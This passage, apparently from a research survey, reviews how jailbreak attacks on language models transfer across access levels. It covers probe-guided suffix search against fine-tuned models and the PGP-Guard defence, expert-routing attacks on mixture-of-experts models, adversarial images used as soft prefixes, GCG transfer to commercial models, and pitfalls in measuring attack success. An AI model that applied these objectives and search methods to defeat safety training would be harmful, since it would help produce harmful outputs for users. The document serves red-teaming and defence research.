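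They next tested whether the base model's activations could predict which jailbreaks would survive fine-tuning. The attacker can't test prompts on the target, so the attacker fine-tunes copies of the base model, checks which jailbreaks still work on them, and trains a linear probe to predict these results from the base model's activations. On a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B held out of the probe's training, accuracy levelled off at around 75% or higher from about layer 15. Accuracy was similar when the held-out version was the only one fine-tuned on mathematics.

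Probes can detect a harmful request very early in a model, but predicting whether a jailbreak will survive fine-tuning takes more of the network. The deeper layers were the most informative for this prediction, so someone with only the first few layers would probably miss much of the relevant information.

Tan and colleagues turned the probes into an attack called Probe-Guided Projection, or PGP. Let h(x) be the base model's activation for a harmful request and h(x′) its activation after the attacker adds a suffix. The attack looks for a suffix with a high value of

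(h(x′) − h(x)) · (u + λv),

averaged over the layers where the probes are accurate. Here u is the direction that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones on the base model, v is the average direction that separates jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning from those that don't, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. The search uses a genetic algorithm.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, on five fine-tuned versions of each base model. The test used 100 AdvBench requests and a language model as judge. For attacks built on the base model, a prompt had to work on both the base model and the target.

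| Base model | GCG built on the base | PGP built on the base | GCG built on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 75.8 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2 | 89.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8 | 71.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 86.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6 | 85.6 | 70.2 |

PGP did better without the target's weights than GCG did with them. This doesn't mean the base model is more useful to an attacker than the target, because someone with the target's weights could use a stronger method than GCG.

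Most of PGP's improvement came from its new goal. On Llama 2 7B, using that goal with a gradient-based token search raised the average success rate from 24% to 57%, and replacing the gradient search with the genetic algorithm raised it to 70%. The attacker also needs few fine-tuned models of their own. On one target, PGP succeeded 59% of the time with one such model, 65% with two and 67% with three.

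### How much fine-tuning protects a model

When Tan and colleagues used PGP against the original models, it succeeded on 87% of requests for Llama 2 7B and 96% for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore lowered its success by about 17 and 20 points, respectively. The fine-tuning was fairly light, with one pass through each of five datasets for general instructions, programming or mathematics. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes on one model made little difference.

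Other kinds of training gave similar results. With LoRA, the attack succeeded as often as with full fine-tuning or slightly more often. Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. Including harmful requests and refusals in the fine-tuning data lowered it by 3 to 16 points on the four models tested. On two 70-billion-parameter models, the success rate ranged from 52% to 64%, but these tests used only LoRA, which may change a model less than full fine-tuning.

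Tan and colleagues also propose a defence called PGP-Guard, which the company applies to the base model before fine-tuning. It changes the weights in two ways without changing the model's output:

- It reorders the hidden units in each feed-forward network, together with the weights that connect to them.
- It multiplies some numbers inside each attention head by secret factors and divides the matching numbers by the same factors. If a query value of 2 becomes 20 and the matching key value of 3 becomes 0.3, their product is still 6.

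The company keeps the order and the factors secret and fine-tunes the altered model. On four base models, PGP-Guard reduced PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Circuit breaking reduced it only to 52–67%. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

The paper attributes the protection to the altered model representing information differently from the public one. But the two models give identical replies before fine-tuning, so any jailbreak that works on one also works on the other. The protection must come from the altered model changing differently during fine-tuning. Reordering alone should have almost no effect in full fine-tuning, because each hidden unit gets the same updates in its new place. Rescaling can matter, because an update of a given size has more effect on a weight that the defence has made smaller. If rescaling is the reason, the defence's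 strength may depend on the company's training settings.

PGP-Guard also requires the company to keep its model's weights private, because someone who obtains them could approximate the secret factors. Guessing the factors is much less effective. When the attacker tried ten random sets for each of three base models, the best attempt reached an average success rate of 29.9%, and each attempt took about 12 GPU hours.

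### From fine-tuned versions to commercial services

In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on fine-tuned versions of a public model with attacks on commercial services from the same developer. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which have layers containing many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token.

Their attack trains a text prefix to influence this selection. The attacker first runs the public model on several kinds of text to see which experts are active when it refuses, when it continues a harmful answer, and when it answers ordinary questions. Each expert i then gets a score sᵢ, which is high if the expert is associated with refusal and low if it is associated with harmful or ordinary answers. If pᵢ is the probability that the router selects expert i, the search lowers

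Σ sᵢpᵢ.

The search begins with the routing goal alone. It then adds the usual goal of making a harmful reply more likely, but keeps the routing goal so that the prefix doesn't lose its effect on the router.

An attack that avoids the refusal experts also needs to keep the experts used for ordinary question answering, because a model without them may stop refusing but produce nothing useful. Fei and colleagues switched off experts directly in a Qwen1.5 model. The success rate was 14% when they chose experts only by their link to refusal and 62% when they used the full score.

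The researchers tested the prefix in three settings. In the white-box setting, the target was the surrogate, the public model they had used to build the prefix. In the gray-box setting, it was a fine-tuned version of that model. In the black-box setting, it was a commercial service, such as GPT-4o mini for a prefix built on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows average success rates, in percent, across six targets in each setting, on AdvBench requests with a safety classifier as judge. FFA is an existing technique that needs no surrogate and asks the model for a supposedly false but realistic procedure.

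| Attack | Same model | Fine-tuned version | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31 | 29 | 0 |
| Misrouter | 43 | 38 | 4 |
| FFA | 36 | 47 | 35 |

The trained attacks remained nearly as effective against fine-tuned versions of the public models but lost almost all their effectiveness against the same developers' commercial services. These services can differ from the public models in size, number of experts, safety training and filters, so an attacker gains much less from a public model by the same developer than from the target's own base model.

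Misrouter succeeded on only 10% of requests to Mistral's service and 2% to DeepSeek's. FFA succeeded on 92% and 96%, so both services were easy to jailbreak, and stronger safety measures don't fully explain Misrouter's drop. Its trained prefix apparently failed to transfer. Combining the prefix with FFA raised the average success rate across the services from 35% to 42% on AdvBench, but only from 35% to 38% on another set of harmful requests.

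The results for fine-tuned versions may make transfer look easier than it usually is. The original Qwen1.5 model answered none of the plain harmful requests, but its fine-tuned version answered 32%. Fine-tuning had evidently weakened its safety training, which would help any attack. This may be one reason GCG lost so little of its success here, compared with about half or more in Tan and colleagues' tests.

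Fine-tuning the weak experts gave more protection. When Fei and colleagues gave extra safety training to the Qwen1.5 experts least associated with harmful requests, Misrouter's success fell from 96% to 30%. Making the router favour the refusal experts reduced it to 44%. They consider both defences inadequate, partly because they can interfere with the experts' specialised roles, but both reduced success by more than half.

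### An image as a soft prefix

Many language models that accept images use a public encoder such as CLIP. A projection layer maps the encoder's output into the language model's token embedding space, and the system joins the resulting vectors to the text embeddings. When the image vectors come first, they act as a soft prefix. Jain and colleagues note that some systems instead combine images and text through cross-modal attention, so the image is not literally a prefix.

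Someone who can upload images therefore has a form of embedding access, limited to vectors that the encoder can produce from an image. Pixels vary almost continuously, so the attacker can optimize the image with ordinary gradient descent. If the goal is to produce a particular encoder output, the attacker needs only the encoder's weights.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, used this approach in an early attack. They split a harmful request into a harmless-sounding question and an image that supplies the forbidden subject. To disguise the image, they started from an innocent picture or random noise and changed its pixels to minimise

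‖E(image) − E(harmful picture)‖²,

where E is the encoder. This typically took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest GPU and didn't involve the language model at all.

They tested the images on two systems, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, with 6,400 queries covering eight kinds of prohibited content. Copying the encoder's output for a harmful picture, or for a picture of harmful words, worked much better than copying CLIP's text embedding of the same words.

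If the match is perfect, the language model receives the same vectors as it would from the harmful picture, so the disguised image can't jailbreak the model any better than the original could. Access to the encoder helps the attacker get the picture past people and filters, but the jailbreak works because the language model fails to refuse a harmful subject when it is presented as an image.

Later work reported image attacks that worked on more systems. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) optimised an image to make harmful replies more likely. The image also jailbroke MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 without access to their weights. Because the likelihood of a harmful reply depends on the language model's output as well as the encoder's, the result doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve with the encoder alone.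 Jain and colleagues consider encoders a lasting weakness because they often keep vulnerabilities from their original training, so image changes designed to fool ordinary classifiers can mislead them too.

Fine-tuning the language model doesn't stop an attacker from disguising a harmful picture. Shayegani and colleagues point out that developers usually freeze the encoder and train only the projection layer and the language model, so the disguised image still produces the same encoder output as the harmful picture. But if fine-tuning teaches the language model to refuse the harmful picture, the model should refuse the disguised version too.

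Changing the encoder may stop the disguised image from matching the harmful picture, but the language model may still answer if someone uploads the harmful picture openly. To restore the disguise, the attacker would need the new encoder's weights or an image that works against both encoders.

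## Transfer to a target that gives no feedback

An attacker may have no part of the target and no way to test anything on it. They can only build a prefix on an unrelated surrogate and send it once. Two models can respond similarly to text while representing it internally with quite different vectors. A text prefix may then work on both, but a soft prefix trained on one will probably fail on the other.

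### Same behaviour, different coordinates

When an attacker sends a text prefix, the target uses its own embedding table to convert the tokens into vectors that suit it. A soft prefix skips this step because it already consists of vectors from the surrogate, which may represent something different in the target.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make this argument precise with two small networks. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and scores it with weights w:

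f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second uses different vectors and weights, related to the first network's by an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw.

If the attacker changes the input by δ, the second network's score is

w̃ · φ̃(x + δ) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ).

Q cancels, so the two networks give the same score for every input, and any change to the input harms both equally.

If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first network's score changes by w · δ, and the second's changes by

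w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

Here Q doesn't cancel. The two effects are the same for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which is rarely true.

For example, let w = (1, −1) and φ(x) = (0, 1), which gives a score of −1. Adding δ = (1, −1) to the internal vector raises the score to 1. Suppose a second network's coordinates differ by a quarter turn. It represents the same input as (1, 0) and has weights (−1, −1), which also gives a score of −1, but adding the same δ leaves the score at −1. With a half turn, the same δ lowers the score to −3.

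### The effect of a random rotation

Suppose that Q is a random rotation and that the attacker can add a vector of limited length. The best choice for attacking the first network points in the direction of w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. For large H, R is close to normally distributed, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. This gives

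average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

At H = 4,096, a common vector length for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average |R| is about 1.2%. R is negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the target in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues prove that the chance of |R| reaching t is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2). At H = 4,096, the chance that a tenth of the effect carries over is therefore less than three in a billion.

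### Soft prefixes and text on real models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to build the attack. Changes to the internal vectors mostly failed to transfer, although those at the first layer sometimes did, perhaps because the networks had diverged least there.

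In one experiment on language models, researchers trained soft prefixes of 80 vectors on AdvBench requests. They split eight models into three groups. Models in the same group used vectors of the same length, because a prefix made of 4,096-number vectors doesn't fit a model that uses 5,120-number vectors. The researchers attacked each model five times and tested the resulting prefixes on the other models in its group. A judge model rated how helpful and harmful the replies were. The prefixes almost never made the other models' replies more harmful. Some prefixes barely worked on the model they were trained on, but the effective ones also failed to transfer.

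Gupta and colleagues ran their text attack on 16 models that accept images, rather than on the same eight, and supplied no image. They optimised each GCG suffix against two of the models and tried it on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed on every request for one model and on none for another. Suffixes tended to work best on models built from the same language model as the two they were optimised on. Sharing an image encoder made little difference.

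This shows that text can transfer, but many of the 16 models were closely related. They may also have been easy targets, because adding image input to a language model can undo its safety training.

Soft prefixes transferred between 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which were the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs. Many worked as well on another version as on the one they were trained on. Other attacks built on a base model have also succeeded on its fine-tuned versions.

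Two similarity measures help explain the difference. Cosine similarity, which compares two models' vectors for the same input number by number, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which inputs each model represents as similar, was above 0.99 between the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs.

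Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves its CKA with another model unchanged but can bring the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors close to zero. Two independent models with high CKA and low cosine similarity may therefore arrange their inputs in much the same way but in different coordinates, as in the toy model.

### Images that jailbreak only one model

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why jailbreak images had transferred so poorly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. An image optimised with white-box access always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other. Images transferred no better between models that shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against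 eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but it also transferred no better to other models.

The adversarial image transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. When models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, the image raised the harmfulness score of the replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built on. It became much less effective against the original model as that model was trained further. An image optimised on eight near-copies worked almost as well as a direct attack against most targets, but it failed against a model with the same components whose training had begun with a separate stage for the projection layer between its image encoder and language model.

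When Gupta and colleagues optimised the projection layer's output directly instead of the image, the attack transferred. They conclude that differences between projection layers stop the images from transferring.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that images give the optimiser too much freedom. A vocabulary of 160,000 allows roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible 20-token suffixes, but there are about 10^1,900,000 images of the size they used. With so many options, the optimiser can easily find an image that exploits quirks of one model or even eight models.

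The soft-prefix experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a prefix of 80 vectors with 4,096 numbers each also has many degrees of freedom. The image classifiers are better evidence for the differing-coordinates explanation, because attacks on them transferred even though an image's pixels can also vary in thousands of directions.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, which converts images into discrete tokens. This conversion blocks gradients, so they used two trained approximations of it. Images optimised with one approximation failed even on Chameleon-7B once the normal conversion was restored, so their failure on other models is little evidence about transfer. Images optimised with the other worked on 47.5% of requests to the normal Chameleon-7B, but on none to Chameleon-30B.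 On LLaVA-1.6, a different kind of model, they worked on 10.0%, compared with 8.8% with no attack.

The best GCG text from Chameleon-7B worked on 41.3% of requests for LLaVA-1.6, but on 6.3% for Chameleon-30B. Another GCG text, optimised on more requests, worked on 7.5% for LLaVA-1.6, slightly worse than no attack. Chameleon is a problem for the theory because it turns images into tokens, much like text, yet its attack images still didn't transfer. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the two Chameleon models represent images differently, but they didn't test this.

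Niu and colleagues, discussed earlier, reported that a jailbreak image worked on several other models, but Gupta and colleagues point out that studies reporting image transfer often pursue easier goals, such as generally toxic text or one specific output. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model helped very little against stronger models. It raised the share of requests that succeeded on GPT-5 from 24% with no attack to 26%, and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%.

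### Where the toy model falls short

Real models don't compute identical functions, so even text attacks can fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a random rotation, because their starting weights and the order of their training data differ. But fine-tuned versions of one model differ by much less than a random rotation.

The 1.2% figure measures a change in a linear score, not a success rate. In the toy model, an attacker could make up for the loss by sending a vector about 80 times longer. If that pushed the score the wrong way, the opposite vector would push it the right way. This wouldn't work so simply on a real language model, which typically rescales its vectors at each layer and then processes them nonlinearly.

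The toy model also assumes that the attacker doesn't know Q. An attacker who knew it could send Q⁻¹δ, which would have the full effect on the second network. With both models' embedding tables, an attacker could try to estimate a map between them from the tokens that the two vocabularies share. Owners of closed models don't publish their embedding tables, so this is mainly possible against models with public weights, where the attacker could train on the target directly.

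### How reliably text transfers

The best-known evidence that adversarial text transfers comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced GCG. They optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table shows success rates in percent.

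| Target | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The column for a single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco is the relevant one for an attacker who sends one prefix once. The rates in the last column are only achievable if the attacker can see when a suffix fails and try the next. The success criterion for PaLM-2 was even looser, because the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies was harmful.

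GPT-3.5 was also related to Vicuna, whose developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this helped their suffixes transfer.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the attack on 13 open models with the same combinations of surrogates. It optimised three suffixes for each combination and reported the average increase in success rate over plain requests. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, but the average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B didn't work on Llama 2 13B, nor did suffixes built on the 13B model work on the 7B model.

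The results are compatible. Meade and colleagues also found transfer to GPT-3.5 and little to GPT-4, and the original attack had almost no success on Claude 2. The studies differ mainly in their choice of targets. The models that resisted had preference-based safety training, in which developers train a model to favour better-rated replies. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much easier to attack. One such model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, yet GCG jailbroke it within a few steps.

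Some of the failures also came from weak attacks. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on Llama 2 13B, but these raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate on new requests with a suffix optimised on Llama 2 7B, but they used a more lenient judge. GCG's results also vary a lot between runs, so one successful suffix is weak evidence of how often the method will produce another.

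### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried each suffix on the other requests.

Their measurements use a *refusal direction* v, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation after adding a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

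a · v − a′ · v.

The strength of the push was the most consistent predictor of success. With other factors held constant, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 on Llama 2 7B. Requests closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less.

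Most of this evidence concerns new requests to the same model. In the one comparison between models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5-3B much more often than the reverse. A stronger push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to tell whether the same was true in that direction. Ball and colleagues also changed GCG to reward a stronger push on Llama 3.2, but this raised success across requests only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

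Optimising for longer can make transfer worse. When Zou and colleagues optimised against four surrogates, success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even as the surrogate loss kept falling. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern in transfer between requests. Suffixes with a low loss on their original request worked on 46.3% of other requests, compared with 71.3% for those with a high loss. An attacker with no feedback can't tell when to stop, because the surrogate loss is still falling when transfer starts to decline.

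*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, using 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests. It measured the similarity of two models by how much each harmless prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in the other. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model also tended to work on models highly similar to it by this measure. Results for less similar pairs were mixed.

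Like CKA, this measure doesn't change if one model's vectors are rotated, so it can predict whether text will transfer, but not whether a soft prefix will. Some researchers argue that models are converging on similar representations as they grow. If they converge only by measures like these, text attacks should transfer more easily, but soft prefixes would still be in the wrong coordinates.

Angell and colleagues also made surrogates more similar to their targets by training them on the targets' replies to harmless instructions. Jailbreaks built on these surrogates transferred better. The attacker must query the target to collect the replies, but doesn't have to send it a harmful request until the attack.

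### Results on recent models

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to optimise a prefix and suffix around an injected instruction on Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded in 24.1% of cases on that model, but injections optimised on small open models like this one did not transfer to GPT-5. GPT-5 was hard to attack even with feedback. An attack that repeatedly rewrote its injection after seeing the target's replies succeeded in only about 5% of cases on GPT-5, compared with 45.2% on Qwen3-4B.

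Readable attacks can transfer much better than GCG strings. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 invented conversations that had drawn the most harmful replies from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged on GPT-5. On a 5-point harm scale, 28 scored at least 4, including 7 that scored 5. These were the strongest attacks from a large search, and both models come from the same developer, so the result is probably near the upper end of what an attacker could expect. *SoK* (2026) made a broader comparison on smaller open targets such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, where the best method transferred about 43% of the time on average.

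The attacker model in *Climbing the Hill* also worked on the newer GPT-6-Luna without training against it. However, the attacker had learned from thousands of replies by GPT-5.6 models, which are far closer to GPT-6-Luna than an unrelated open model would be.

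## What measured success says about each access assumption

An attacker with extra access doesn't have to use it. Someone who has a model's weights can ignore them, send text and read the replies, as a black-box attacker would. If B is the set of attacks possible with black-box access and W is the set possible with white-box access, then W contains B, so

best success rate in W ≥ best success rate in B.

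The best achievable success rate can't fall as access grows if the target, judge and number of attempts stay the same.

Published results often don't follow this order. In one of the searches described earlier, an attacker who read only replies jailbroke GPT-4.1 mini far more often than one who read log-probabilities. The inequality still holds because it concerns the best possible attack, while an experiment tests particular methods and budgets. A working prefix may also exist even if no search finds it.

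Black-box attacks have also beaten white-box attacks on image classifiers, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats as a warning sign. Some defences spoil the gradients that an attack follows without removing the underlying weakness, so an attack that ignores gradients does better. Another warning sign is an attack that fails even with no effective limit on how much it may change the input.

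An attack's measured success rate is only a lower bound on the success rate of the best attack with the same or greater access. If an attack that uses only the model's replies succeeds in 90% of cases, the best white-box attack on the same system succeeds in at least 90%. But if a white-box attack succeeds in only 10%, a better attack might succeed far more often, even with less access.

Some kinds of access can't be ranked this way because neither allows all of the attacks that the other does. For example, one attacker may be able to write the start of the reply without seeing any probabilities, while another sees the probabilities but can't write any of the reply.

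### What counts as a success

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken many claims about attack success to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients wouldn't fix that comparison, because the two numbers measure different things. An attack's measured success depends on which requests the researchers test, what they count as harmful, how they combine several attempts into one result, and what the attacker can do.

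Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so at least one succeeds 57% of the time. One paper could report 10% and another 57% for the same attack on the same model.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If the attack always works on one request in ten and never on the others, its single-attempt rate is also 10%, but eight attempts still give 10%. If it has a 20% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the rest, eight attempts give about 42%. Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-eight rate therefore requires knowing how success varies between requests.

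Chouldechova and colleagues measured how attack success varied across 100 harmful requests at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The average success of a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests became much more varied as the temperature rose. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same reply every time, so repeating a request gains nothing.

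An attacker who collects many replies also has to recognise the useful one. Chouldechova and colleagues counted success in two ways. In the first, a separate scoring model picked the best reply and the judge assessed only that one. In the second, the judge picked the best reply. The second method can't give a lower success rate than the first, because it counts a success whenever the judge would score any of the replies as one.

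Several other choices affect the rate:

- **Opening or full answer.** A judge may accept any reply that doesn't refuse, or require a full harmful answer. The stricter rule gave a much lower rate for the embedding attacks described earlier.
- **Seen or unseen requests.** An attack usually works more often on the requests it was optimised for than on new ones.
- **Queries allowed.** A search may query the target hundreds of times and then count as one successful attack. Its rate isn't comparable with that of a fixed string sent once.

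Measured success also depends on what text the judge receives. *SoK*, which reviews 272 studies of prompt security and adds its own experiments, tested this on Qwen3-8B's stored replies to one attack that uses a helper model to rewrite each request. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, labeled 83% to 94% of the replies harmful, depending on the helper model, when it received the rewritten prompt with each reply. It labeled only 3% to 18% of the same replies harmful when it received the original request instead. A judge that received only the replies labeled 27% to 61% of them harmful.

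### The same attacks on hosted and open models

*SoK* keeps the requests, the judge and most other settings the same across its main experiments. It tests 16 black-box attacks on six models accessed through hosted interfaces, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on five open models that the researchers ran themselves. The table gives the average percentage of requests for which the attacks succeeded, according to the judge that was given only the replies.

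| | Hosted models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3 | 36.0 |
| Harmful answer only under attack | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Harmful answer only without the attack | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5 | 36.8 |

The attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups, although the last row makes the open models look more vulnerable. The two rates differed by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The last row is the first plus the second minus the third, apart from rounding.

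The attacker also had only black-box access in both columns, so the gap in the last row reflects differences between the models, such as their size and safety training. It does not measure what an attacker gains from having the weights.

The third row shows why a low success rate can be misleading. Many of the attacks disguise a request as computer code, reversed words or a picture made of characters, and a weaker model may not understand the disguised request. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to an average of 24.8% under attack. In one case, it wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked directly, then returned an empty reply when the attack turned the request into a programming task. A failed attack doesn't make the model safe, because an attacker could go back to the plain request.

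The researchers first tried 300 requests on 29 models without any attack, then kept the 50 that the models answered most often and the 50 they answered least often, so the absolute rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

On the open models, they also ran four attacks that need more than replies. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Plain request | Best of 16 black-box attacks | Best of four attacks with more access |
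|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 | 71.0 | 81.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 97.0 | 78.0 |

The best black-box attack on each of these models was GPTFUZZER, in which a language model rewrites existing jailbreak prompts. Its success rate averaged 84.6% with at most ten queries per request. In this experiment, an attacker with full access could raise the average by about six points, to 90.6%, by using GPTFUZZER on Qwen3-8B and one of the other attacks on the remaining models.

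Even that gain didn't come from gradients. The two most successful of the four attacks were IFSJ, which supplies examples of harmful requests being answered and needs logits, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm. Both can work from scores, so an attacker with gray-box access to token probabilities could run similar searches.

GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on only 8.2% of requests, compared with 36.0% for plain requests. Its suffixes apparently spoiled many answers that the models would have given without them. *SoK* lists 500 steps with a batch size of 1. If the batch size is the number of candidates per step, this version tried about 500 candidates instead of the usual 256,000. In that case, its low success rate is evidence about the small search budget rather than the value of gradients.

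### One attack under different system prompts

The same attack on the same model can succeed at different rates under different system prompts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* built attacks on seven open models without a system prompt, then added ordinary system prompts and sent the same attack text. Five of the system prompts described personalities, such as a conscientious or an anxious person, and none mentioned safety. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request under all of them.

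The study used the attacks PAIR (which reads replies), LAA (which reads token log-probabilities), and AutoDAN. The table gives the percentage success rate without a system prompt, then the lowest and highest rates with the five personality prompts. Each rate comes from 50 AdvBench requests at temperature zero, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | PAIR (black-box) | LAA (gray-box) | AutoDAN (labelled white-box) |
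|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 (0–8) | 2 (10–58) | 16 (16–18) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 (0–14) | 14 (6–38) | 0 (0–10) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 (4–6) | 88 (72–84) | 0 (0–0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (2–12) | 90 (38–86) | 54 (2–58) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 (12–18) | 92 (90–96) | 86 (76–90) |
| Mistral-7B | 16 (12–26) | 98 (92–100) | 8 (8–20) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36 (26–40) | 96 (94–98) | 82 (82–86) |

Without a system prompt, LAA, the gray-box attack, beat AutoDAN, the supposedly white-box one, on six of the seven models. The exception was Llama 2 7B, where AutoDAN led by 16% to 2%. When the system prompt described a conscientious person, LAA led on that model by 58% to 16%. Treating each attack as typical of its access level would therefore lead to opposite conclusions from these two tests.

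The prompts could also weaken an attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt describing an agreeable person cut AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. The same personality could help one attack and hinder another, so no personality was generally safe.

The effect also occurred with role prompts that users had shared online, not just descriptions of personality. Across 15 such prompts, which included instructions to act as an English tutor or a data analyst, LAA's success on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% to 86%.

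Smaller differences deserve less weight because the highest of five rates will often exceed the original by one or two requests out of 50, or two to four points, by chance. The study found a higher rate with at least one personality prompt in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, but some of those increases were no larger than that.

The largest effect also depended on the choice of requests. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, the description of a conscientious person raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other sets of harmful requests, LAA never succeeded on that model, with or without a personality prompt. The judge in those two tests counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

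Without a system prompt, LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B also rose with temperature, from 2% at zero to 20% at one, the setting LAA's developers used.

The study also tested whether knowing the system prompt in advance helps an attacker. The researchers rebuilt the LAA attacks with each personality prompt in place, but success didn't generally increase. About 80% of the optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B were identical to the earlier ones, so the search had hardly adapted to the prompt. A more thorough search might make better use of the system prompt.

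### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a fair test must let the attacker adapt to the defence and use considerable computing power. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

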